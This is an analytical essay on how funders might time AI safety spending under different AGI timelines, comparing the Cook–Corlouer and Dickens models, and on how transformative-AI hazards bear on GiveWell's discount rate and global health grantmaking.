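Cook and Corlouer set d at 2% to account for other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work useless. The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and by close to 8.5% a year after a decade. If none of it were spent, it would almost quadruple in ten years.

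### Finding the best schedule

The test of moving a dollar between dates still works, except that the dollar can now go into research, influence or savings. Under the best plan it is worth the same in all three. What it is worth in research depends on the value of one more unit of research at time s, which is

∫ p(t) × e^(−dt) × (slope of the success curve at t) × e^(−0.03 × (t − s)) dt, summed from s onward.

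A unit of research bought today can help at every later arrival date, less whatever has faded by then.

If the slope never changed and the hazard were constant, the value of a unit of research would fall at the rate h + d, and the ordinary spending rule would apply. An extra dollar buys an amount of research proportional to 1/x^0.7, so eta is 0.7 for research. By the same reasoning, it is about 0.8 for influence. In the running example, these values give spending rates of 13.6% for research and 12.5% for influence. As before, fading would not affect the timing.

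With an S-shaped curve, the slope changes with how prepared the funder will be decades from now, which depends on what the funder spends today. No formula gives the answer, so Cook and Corlouer find it numerically. They know the starting stocks, and in their model any money or research left in 2100, when the period ends, has no value. A computer starts with a trial path for money, research and influence over the whole period, then adjusts it until it fits the conditions at both ends.

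### Spending rates for nine cases

Cook and Corlouer varied the date AGI arrives and the difficulty of the safety problem. If AGI arrives immediately, the chance of success is 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The chance also rises more slowly with preparedness when the problem is harder. By their formula, raising it to 50% takes about 5.5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

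The table gives the average yearly spending rate for 2022–2030. The figures in brackets show the gain in the chance of success, after discounting, compared with a funder who always spends 2% a year on research and 2% on influence.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
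| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

The bottom row shows ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different passages. In every case the rate is above the 3% or less they thought funders were spending in 2022. About half the money goes to research and half to influence.

The gains are proportional, so a 15% gain might raise the chance of success from 28% to 32%. In Cook and Corlouer's default case, starting with 50% more money raises the chance of success by 22%, so a 15% gain from better timing is worth roughly as much as starting with a third more money. But the gain is only 5–15% over a funder who spends whatever the money earns. With growth of 20%, that funder also spends quickly at first.

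In *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, Irlam (2017) found gains of a similar size for an individual donor with random investment returns. The best schedule did 29% more good than giving a nearly constant amount if the donor discounted at 3% a year, and 19% more at 10%. How the donor invested mattered more. Holding shares in small, cheaply priced companies instead of a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds added 101% to the good done at the lower discount rate and 29% at the higher one. Those figures depend on Irlam's assumption that such shares would return an average of 6.5% a year and the mix 2.9%.

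A month after the original results, Cook instead looked for a single schedule that did well across random draws of nearly all the inputs. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best was about 8% before and 6% after. Cook warned that he had used few samples, but the 4% schedule used as the slow benchmark in the table falls within the best constant range here. A constant rate has to be lower to leave enough money for worlds where AGI comes late, and averaging expected waits lowers the rate for the same reason.

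### Why a harder problem can speed up or slow down spending

When the median arrival date for transformative AI is 2030, making the problem harder raises the spending rate from 25% to 35%, but with the two later medians it lowers the rate. The shape of the success curve probably explains both effects.

In the easy case, the first extra unit of preparedness raises the chance of success by 3.8 percentage points, and a unit at the steepest part of the curve raises it by 5, so the funder gains little by waiting to reach that part. In the hard case, the first unit adds only 0.2 points and a unit at the steepest part adds 1.25, more than six times as much. A funder with decades available does better to let the money grow until it can buy enough preparedness to reach the steepest part.

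With AGI likely within eight years, there is no time for that. Spending $500 million a year adds about 6.5 units of research annually. If influence grew at the same pace, an easy problem would reach even odds of success within a year, and the funder could save much of the money in case AGI came late. A hard problem would take about ten years to reach the same odds, so the funder spends as fast as diminishing returns allow.

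The same curve makes the spending rate depend on the funder's wealth, which it does not under the ordinary rule. With ten times the money, Cook and Corlouer's funder spends a much larger share each year, because it can reach the steep part of the curve. With a tenth of the money, the funder saves, betting that AGI will arrive late. This bet is seldom the best plan when AGI is likely soon. For it to be best, the chance of success now must be low, the funder must be able to reach the steep part within a few decades, the discount rate must be low, and influence must either stay affordable or matter little.

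Betting on early arrival can also make sense. If research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence quickly fades or becomes expensive, the funder should spend fast even if its median forecast for transformative AI is 2050.

### What a warning would be worth

Cook and Corlouer also let the funder learn, shortly beforehand, exactly when AGI will arrive. With six months' notice and 10% of the money to spend in that time, the discounted chance of success rose by 36%. With a year's notice and 20% of the money, it rose by 56%. In their model, a funder who will get a warning also spends faster before it comes, instead of holding money back for it. They suspect this is because a warning acts like extra starting money, which also raised the spending rate.

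These figures are unreliable because, as Trammell pointed out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the value of spending after the warning relative to spending before it depends on the unit of money. Cook and Corlouer use an exponent of 0.3 for research before the warning and 0.05 after it. Suppose the funder spends $400 million in six months, a rate of $800 million a year. If money is measured in millions, 800^0.05 is 1.4 and 800^0.3 is 7.4, so a month of research at that rate achieves 19% as much after the warning as before. If the same spending is measured in billions, 0.8^0.05 is 0.99 and 0.8^0.3 is 0.94, so a month of research achieves slightly more after the warning than before.

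Cook replied that the mistake does not affect the nine main cases, because they include no warning. He proposed keeping the same exponent before and after the warning and multiplying the result by a constant, which would remove the problem. In the later discussion of ScienceMon's post, Cook called the original treatment "subtly problematic" and said he had not recomputed the results. Nobody yet knows whether a warning would still speed up early spending in a corrected version. Manifund's point that grants take time to produce results is another reason to expect less from last-minute money than the 36% and 56% suggest.

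Trammell's broader objection was that the approach was largely on the right track only for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, not for someone who controls part of it and has to guess how others will respond. The second case is a game between donors, like the one in his own work, and it soon becomes too hard to solve as the modeller adds detail. Cook accepted the point but thought modelling a single funder was a good enough approximation, since the main funders share a goal and AI companies mostly do not change their plans in response. The table therefore estimates the right pace for the field as a whole, not for a small donor's own endowment.

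Another commenter suspected that spending at these rates would do harm, for example by giving the movement a reputation for waste, or that funders would run out of worthwhile projects. The model assumes an endless supply of projects, each a little worse than the last. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that funders in 2022 had too few staff to vet grants, and that returns might improve as grant-makers expanded. The model cannot represent such an improvement because its exponents are constant.

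### Why Dickens's earlier model never exceeds 5% a year

Dickens published a simpler model in 2021, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* Once a decade, a donor decides how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows how much research will be enough. If total spending by the time AGI arrives has reached the required amount, AGI is friendly. If not, everyone dies. The good that survivors get is the logarithm of the money left, so the value of an arrival at a given date is

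(chance that spending so far is enough) × log(money left).

If the median date for transformative AI is ten years away, the donor cuts spending from 5% a year to 1–2% after the first decade. If it is a century away, the donor spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year.

The second factor accounts for most of the gap between these rates and Cook and Corlouer's. In Dickens's model, every dollar spent on research reduces what the donor can enjoy afterwards, whereas Cook and Corlouer give leftover money no value. An earlier draft of Dickens's model also gave it no value, and the donor spent far more each decade, sometimes everything at once. For comparison, the logarithmic rule gives a spending rate of 5% a year in the running example when b, the after-arrival value, is 12.

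A commenter objected that an altruist should simply maximise the chance of friendly AGI, since a good outcome would be astronomically valuable whether or not any donor had money left. Dickens replied that he had no settled view of the world after AGI. He had included the value of leftover money because a model with no other use for money will obviously favour spending it on safety, so the result is stronger if shorter timelines still speed up spending when money has other uses. This is a reasonable defence of the direction of the result, but it does not support the 5%. In his 2026 model, Dickens instead assumes that money is worthless after the singularity.

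The logarithm also makes the result depend on the unit of money, a problem much like the one Trammell found. Extinction counts as zero, and so does surviving with one unit of money, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If $4 billion is left, losing half of the money reduces the value of survival by 8% when the unit is a million dollars and by 50% when it is a billion. In the second case, the donor will be much more reluctant to pay for research. A modeller could avoid this by stating directly how bad extinction is compared with losing half the money.

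Two other assumptions favour waiting. Dickens assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a donor can save for decades and then buy all the research at once. Under Cook and Corlouer's exponents, that would be very wasteful. Dickens also needed ten-year steps to keep the calculation manageable, so the model treats AGI in two years the same as AGI in nine.

### Growing the field before using it

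Both models treat money as the scarce resource. When a commenter asked Dickens about labour, he reran the program with people in place of money. Assuming a 20% yearly return on recruiting and training and a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, he found that in the best plan everyone worked on building the field until 2050, after which about 30% of each decade's labour went to research. He was not sure he had modelled it correctly.

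Cook and Corlouer's second model has a similar structure. The funder has a stock of capacity that includes skills, people and trust as well as money, and can use some of it up on direct work that soon loses its value. With a median AGI date of 2030, the best plan uses 5–10% of capacity a year on direct work, compared with up to 3% for the later medians. Direct work peaks after the most likely date for AGI, which led one commenter to wonder whether the model must be wrong.

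This result comes from the assumed growth in capacity, 40% a year at first and 20% later, which is faster than the chance of AGI falls after its peak. At 20% a year, the field would be 165 times as large after 28 years. A donor who doubts that a field can grow like that should expect the best plan to include more direct work early on.

### Which inputs events have overtaken

Cook and Corlouer reached the $4 billion figure by assuming that about 15% of the roughly $32 billion in wealth behind effective altruism would go to AI safety. The figure was out of date within weeks because more than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The same method gives about $2.3 billion without his wealth.

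Cook and Corlouer's figure for the field's capital has since become too low. Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) starts from Ransohoff's figure of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets and reduces it to account for how much donors can sell, how fast they pay out and which causes they choose. If a twentieth of the $370 billion went to AI safety, the field would have $18.5 billion, more than four times what Cook and Corlouer assumed. In their model, a richer funder spends a larger share of its capital each year.

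The total spent so far has changed as much. The model's starting stocks are based on an estimate that funders had spent $365 million on research and influence by 2022. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 to 2026 alone are more than four times that. A new run would need a much larger starting stock of research and a new guess at how likely success is today.

The table's dates should be read as the number of years to the median. A 2030 median was a little over seven years away in October 2022, about as far as the median in the running example is now. The first column therefore applies to the donor in that example, with rates of 25–35%, roughly double what the ordinary rule gives at an eta of 0.7. The expert panel's 2050 falls between the second and third columns. The AI Futures Project's forecast has a shorter time to the median than any of the nine cases.

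The 20% growth rate was an estimate of how fast the movement's total wealth had risen since 2015, so it included new donors' money as well as investment returns. Only the returns are relevant to an individual donor. Cook and Corlouer's guess about the length of a warning has held up better. They set it at half a year, their estimate of how far a less careful developer would be behind the leader. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months.

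Cook said in 2022 that he hoped to publish an update assuming less funding and shorter timelines, but he does not appear to have done so. Gan's models, the newest that include a stock of safety knowledge, concern how an AI company divides its computing power rather than how a donor spends an endowment. They cover the roughly 18 months between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts. Danger accumulates throughout this period, and safety knowledge reduces it as soon as researchers have it, so the outcome does not depend on a single arrival date alone.

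Gan (2026) finds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety work should come early in that period if it takes its computing power from customers. Doing this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51% in one scenario, and from 25% to 14% in another. In the companion paper, waiting could be better if later research is more productive or if early knowledge loses value as AI changes. A donor earns a return on money it has not yet spent, whereas a company in these models earns no return on safety work it postpones, so the case for early spending applies only partly to donors.

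### Checking a model of this kind

Anyone building or rerunning such a model should first vary eta and the return together. Cook and Corlouer's 90% interval for the research exponent runs from 0.1 to 0.6, so eta runs from 0.9 down to 0.4. The table applies the ordinary rule to the running example.

| Research exponent | eta | 5% return | 20% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 12% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 14% | 7% |
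| 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% | save everything |

Weaker diminishing returns speed up spending at a 5% return and slow it down at 20%. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder's money grows by 20% a year at first, yet they found that weaker diminishing returns speed up spending, and called this unsurprising. Units may again be part of the reason. Their test weakened diminishing returns by raising the exponent from 0.15 to 0.45. With money in millions, this also quadruples the research that $100 million buys in a year, from 2 units to 8. A cleaner test would rescale the equation so that current spending buys the same amount of research at every exponent.

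A numerical search can also stop at a schedule that is better than similar schedules but not the best overall. Cook and Corlouer say that their method does not always find the best schedule, which is partly why they call their gains lower bounds. Starting the search from several guesses helps. If any constant spending rate beats the "optimal" schedule, the search has failed.

Dynamic programming, the method Irlam used, is a more thorough check. It works out the best choice in the final year for each level of wealth on a grid, then steps back one year at a time, using the results for the later years. This finds the best plan as precisely as the grid's spacing allows. Irlam's version needed about 2 billion look-ups and took ten minutes on one core of a 2015 computer. An equally fine grid for money, research and influence, with fixed growth, would need about 500 times as many look-ups. That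 would take three and a half days on the same machine, which was inconvenient in 2022 but would cost little now.

Cook and Corlouer worried most about their model's omission of research by people the funder does not pay. They reasoned that a little of this research makes no difference, and that a great deal of it makes the funder's schedule matter very little. The amount could become very large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce this risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year, some 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

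Between those extremes, outside research can favour spending either sooner or later. If other people's work adds 20 units of preparedness over the next decade, success in Cook and Corlouer's easy case is likely anyway. The funder's next unit is then worth about a quarter of what it is worth today, which is a reason to spend now. In the hard case, the same 20 units move the funder towards the steep part of the curve, so the next unit is worth 2.4 times as much as today and there is reason to wait.

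## Applying the hazard to global health and other causes

TAI could affect the work of donors who aren't trying to influence it, such as those who buy malaria nets or campaign for farm animals. It could remove the need for their work, end the world or change which programmes are effective. The hazard therefore affects both when to give and how much of each grant's benefit arrives before TAI does. The kind of benefit matters less for pain relief, which does all its good within hours, than for better schooling, which raises a child's earnings for decades.

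### How much of a grant's benefit arrives in time

Suppose a grant's benefits would flow evenly for T years but stop when TAI arrives. Each year's benefit counts only if TAI is still absent, so the grant keeps a share

(1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)

of its value. If the benefits start only after D years, the share is smaller by a factor of e^(−hD).

| Benefits without TAI | h = 3% | h = 10% | h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
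| All at once | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Evenly over 5 years | 93% | 79% | 37% |
| Evenly over 30 years | 66% | 32% | 7% |
| Evenly over 40 years, starting after 8 | 46% | 11% | under 1% |

At a 10% hazard, a programme with 30 years of benefits must look 3.2 times as good before allowing for TAI as one with immediate benefits to be equally worth funding. At a 3% hazard, it must look 1.5 times as good. If the two look equally good before allowing for TAI, and the value of each is logarithmic in its budget, a donor who assumes a 10% hazard should put 76% of the money into the programme with immediate benefits.

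Like a lead time, this loss doesn't affect the spending rate under a constant hazard, but it does under other forecasts. If TAI will certainly arrive in five years, a donor who funds only 30-year programmes should start by giving 40% of the endowment a year instead of 20%, because a grant made today has five years to work and a grant made in year four has only one year. The donor who gives equal weight to hazards of 50% and 3% should cut the rate from 7.4% to 4.4%, because long-lasting programmes do most of their good if the 3% hazard is correct.

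### The argument that GiveWell's discount rate is too low

GiveWell, which estimates charities' cost-effectiveness and recommends the best, already discounts some later benefits. In an internal document, GiveWell (2020) set a rate of 4% a year for gains in income. Of this, 1.7 percentage points reflect the lower value of extra income as people get richer, and 0.9 points account for side benefits of income, such as less stress and better nutrition, that compound over time. The other 1.4 points cover "temporal uncertainty", the chance that a catastrophe, political instability or a major change in economic structure prevents the benefits.

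OscarD (2022) argued in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* that TAI is that kind of event. He converted two forecasts from August 2022 into yearly chances. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra put even odds on TAI by 2040, which implied 3.8% a year, and a survey of experts had a median of 2059, which implied 1.9%. Both figures are now out of date, since Cotra and later surveys have moved to earlier dates. OscarD concluded that GiveWell's total discount rate should rise to about 7% on Cotra's forecast or 5% on the survey's, which would lower the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by about 45% or 19%, respectively.

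Deworming is so sensitive because its benefits come mainly from decades of higher earnings, as *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, OscarD's companion post, explains. Benefits that start after eight years and last for forty, as in the bottom row of the table, reproduce both of his results, which makes it possible to update them. Adding a 3% hazard, in line with the expert panel's forecast, brings GiveWell's rate to the same 7%. Adding the running example's 10% leaves deworming with 18% of its original estimate. (The table's 11% is lower because it assumes no earlier discounting.)

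OscarD also wanted GiveWell to use a range of discount rates instead of a single figure. Under the two hazard views of 50% and 3%, applying the average hazard of 26.5% would leave deworming with 3% of its value. Averaging the values calculated under each view would leave 27%, nearly all of it from the slow view, which has the 3% hazard.

### Late arrival in poor countries and longer lives

Michael St. Jules objected in a comment on OscarD's post that TAI could take years to affect the poorest countries. If it takes five, a programme with 30 years of benefits keeps 47% of its value at a 10% hazard, compared with 32% if there is no delay. Another commenter, RobertM, doubted that the delay would change the discount rate by more than a few percent. He may be right about the size, since a five-year delay has about the same effect as cutting the hazard from 10% to 6%. But that four-point reduction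 is as large as GiveWell's whole discount rate.

A delay in TAI's benefits reaching poor countries also makes leftover money more useful, because people there would still need help after TAI arrives. Extinction would affect those countries without any delay, so the value of leftover money depends on the chance of survival. If the donor expects five more years of need and an 80% chance that everyone survives, b is about 4 and the spending rate falls from 11% to 7.9%.

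Since a saved child would live on in an abundant world, St. Jules would discount life-saving charities only for extinction or global catastrophe. If a share q of TAI arrivals ends in extinction, a saved life keeps

(1 − q) + q × (1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)

of its value. A child with 60 more years to live keeps 83% at a 10% hazard if q is 20%, and 58% if q is 50%. A donor who wrongly treated every arrival as the end of the benefit would count only 17%.

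Saving a child's life could even be worth more with TAI than without it, since the child may live to benefit from much better medicine. With q at 20%, the risk of extinction reduces the child's life expectancy by ten years. If a good outcome adds more than about 12.5 years to the lives of those who reach it, the gain outweighs that loss. OscarD accepted these points and suggested that people alive today might have a life expectancy of over 100. The argument holds only if the donor values the extra years about as much as ordinary ones and TAI would not have saved the child anyway. The second condition is a small worry for programmes that work within a couple of years.

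The effect of abundance on income programmes is less clear. The forum post *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people* suggests that very fast growth should make donors much less excited about deworming. But if deworming raises earnings by a fixed percentage and value is logarithmic in income, the increase is worth just as much to someone fourteen times richer. GiveWell's 1.7 points assume an eta of 1.59, which would make the increase worth about a fifth as much to that person. There is no gain if AI does most of the work and a person's income no longer depends on their health or schooling. An analyst who enters abundance as faster growth should leave it out of the hazard to avoid counting it twice.

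### Where GiveWell's rate stands today

GiveWell later commissioned Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, completed in 2023. The reviewers recommended raising the rate slightly, to 4.3%, because they expected incomes to grow slightly faster. They kept the 1.4 points for temporal uncertainty, partly because groups linked to effective altruism used rates of 0.1% to 2.3% for existential risk. That comparison leaves out the case OscarD had in mind, in which everyone survives but the economy changes radically.

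GiveWell does not mention AI in its explanation of the 1.4 points, and it does not appear to have published a newer explanation that does. Even if all 1.4 points reflected the chance of TAI arriving, they would imply a median arrival date almost 50 years away. GiveWell may have good reasons to expect TAI that late, or to think that TAI would leave the benefits of its grants intact, but it has not explained them.

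Simply raising the 1.4 points to include the full TAI hazard would create a different problem. GiveWell did not discount deaths averted in 2020, but Rethink Priorities describes a later approach that discounts health benefits for temporal uncertainty alone. Under that approach, the higher rate would treat economic abundance as if it cancelled the benefit of saving a life, as extinction would. Joshi, writing for the charity analysts SoGive, had already criticized GiveWell for applying the risk of catastrophe inconsistently across outcomes. A better method would use one rate for extinction, which affects all benefits, and another for economic change, which affects only some income benefits.

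### Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Its main reason, according to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), was that it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, both from Good Ventures, its main funding partner, and from others. It therefore wants to fund more now, while saving a life is cheaper, and to help charities grow enough to use the later money. It called the increase a one-off surge and warned that the expected money might never come.

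Coefficient Giving named TAI as "a secondary factor" in its spending increase. It expects that TAI could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for global health giving if people navigate it safely. A higher chance of TAI or an earlier date is therefore a reason to spend a fixed pot of money faster, as in the spending rule. Coefficient Giving's leaders have different forecasts, and it did not estimate how much of the increase was due to TAI. A third factor was Good Ventures' long-standing preference for spending faster.

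GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes unmet needs, a larger research team and the prospect of substantial new donations, but does not mention AI. Coefficient Giving's September follow-up, *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), does not mention AI timelines either, and again stresses future funding and the time charities need to grow.

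Commentators have gone further and concluded that AI wealth and short timelines now determine the budget for malaria nets. The claim about wealth is a reasonable guess, although neither Coefficient Giving nor GiveWell named an AI company as the source of the money. Coefficient Giving wrote that the future money depends on "some extremely volatile assets", and its chief executive, Berger, has estimated how much new philanthropic money will come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The claim about timelines overstates a factor that Coefficient Giving ranked second and GiveWell did not mention.

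The expansion also offers a rough estimate of eta in global health. GiveWell lowered its threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark in a year when its grants were set to rise from $418 million to about $1 billion. If the threshold measures the value of the last dollar, eta is about a third. The true figure is probably higher, because GiveWell's research team roughly doubled in two years and found more good programmes to fund. Low values of eta make the forecast matter more:

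| eta | Spending rate, h = 3% | Spending rate, h = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2% | 23% |
| 2/3 | 3.5% | 14% |
| 1 | 4% | 11% |

GiveWell plans to make at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 through 2032, according to its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* and related posts. If it spreads the grants evenly, it should expect to disburse about a quarter of the money after TAI arrives if the hazard is 10%, and about two-thirds if it is 50%. Some of that money could still do a lot of good if TAI's effects reach poor countries late.

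Coefficient Giving has begun to fund work on what TAI would change. ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million call for proposals on global health in an era of transformative AI. The budget is at most 3% of the GiveWell commitment. The call covers research, policy and implementation, but not developing AI tools for particular health problems. Mousa, the programme officer who announced it, wrote that global health philanthropy "has historically assumed relative continuity with the past".

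### Advice for grantmakers outside AI

Conrad (2026) argues in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that most grantmakers outside AI have prepared for a large influx of new money but not for TAI itself. Conrad, who funds work on alternatives to meat, was about 70% confident in some version of this claim. He cites the 2024 American election as a precedent. Global health and climate funders faced a roughly even chance of a second Trump administration, yet most were unprepared when it dismantled the aid agency USAID.

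Conrad considers a 25–60% chance of TAI within five years, or a hazard of 6–18% a year. He recommends funding whatever will still hold a field back once science moves much faster. If AI will soon speed up research on cultivated meat, for example, funding that research becomes less useful and funding campaigns for regulatory approval becomes more useful. This differs from the advice to favour quick benefits, because such a campaign may take years and bring most of its benefits after TAI arrives.

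He also thinks some neglected projects could be 10 to 100 times as good as a funder's usual grants if TAI comes soon. At a 10% hazard, there is a 39% chance of TAI within five years. A project that is ten times as good in that case and worthless otherwise is worth 3.9 ordinary grants, and even at a 3% hazard it is worth 1.4. But the multiple of ten is a guess, and a funder would need to identify real projects before relying on it.

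The case for focusing on futures with TAI may be strongest for animal charities. A commenter on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* reasoned that persuading people to stop eating animals is so hard that animals probably face a bleak future without TAI. Animal charities might therefore do best by focusing on futures where TAI arrives and large reductions in suffering become possible. A donor who agrees should not treat TAI's arrival as the end of a grant's benefits, because the grant is meant to improve the years that follow.

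Dicentra, replying to Conrad, found it "very weird and confusing" that someone would come to expect TAI so soon without reconsidering whether to work on making it go well. Conrad agreed that grantmakers should consider switching, and had been thinking about it himself. But he thought few would, because they know their own fields and an AI charity's experienced staff would make better AI grantmakers. He admitted his advice might still be a form of denial. A later commenter on *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* added that such grantmakers could do harm by drawing funders away from AI safety.

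Conrad's defence works better for grantmakers than for donors, because a malaria specialist's knowledge is much harder to transfer to AI safety than a donor's money. Donors may still struggle to judge AI safety grants, which rarely have evidence as good as a trial of malaria nets. In the discussion that ScienceMon started, Jackson Wagner proposed looking for grants between the two causes, such as getting AI-developed medicines to poor countries quickly, but was unsure how many would be highly effective. A donor who cares mainly about people alive today can also have a consistent reason to stay with global health if they think outside money is unlikely to change how TAI goes.
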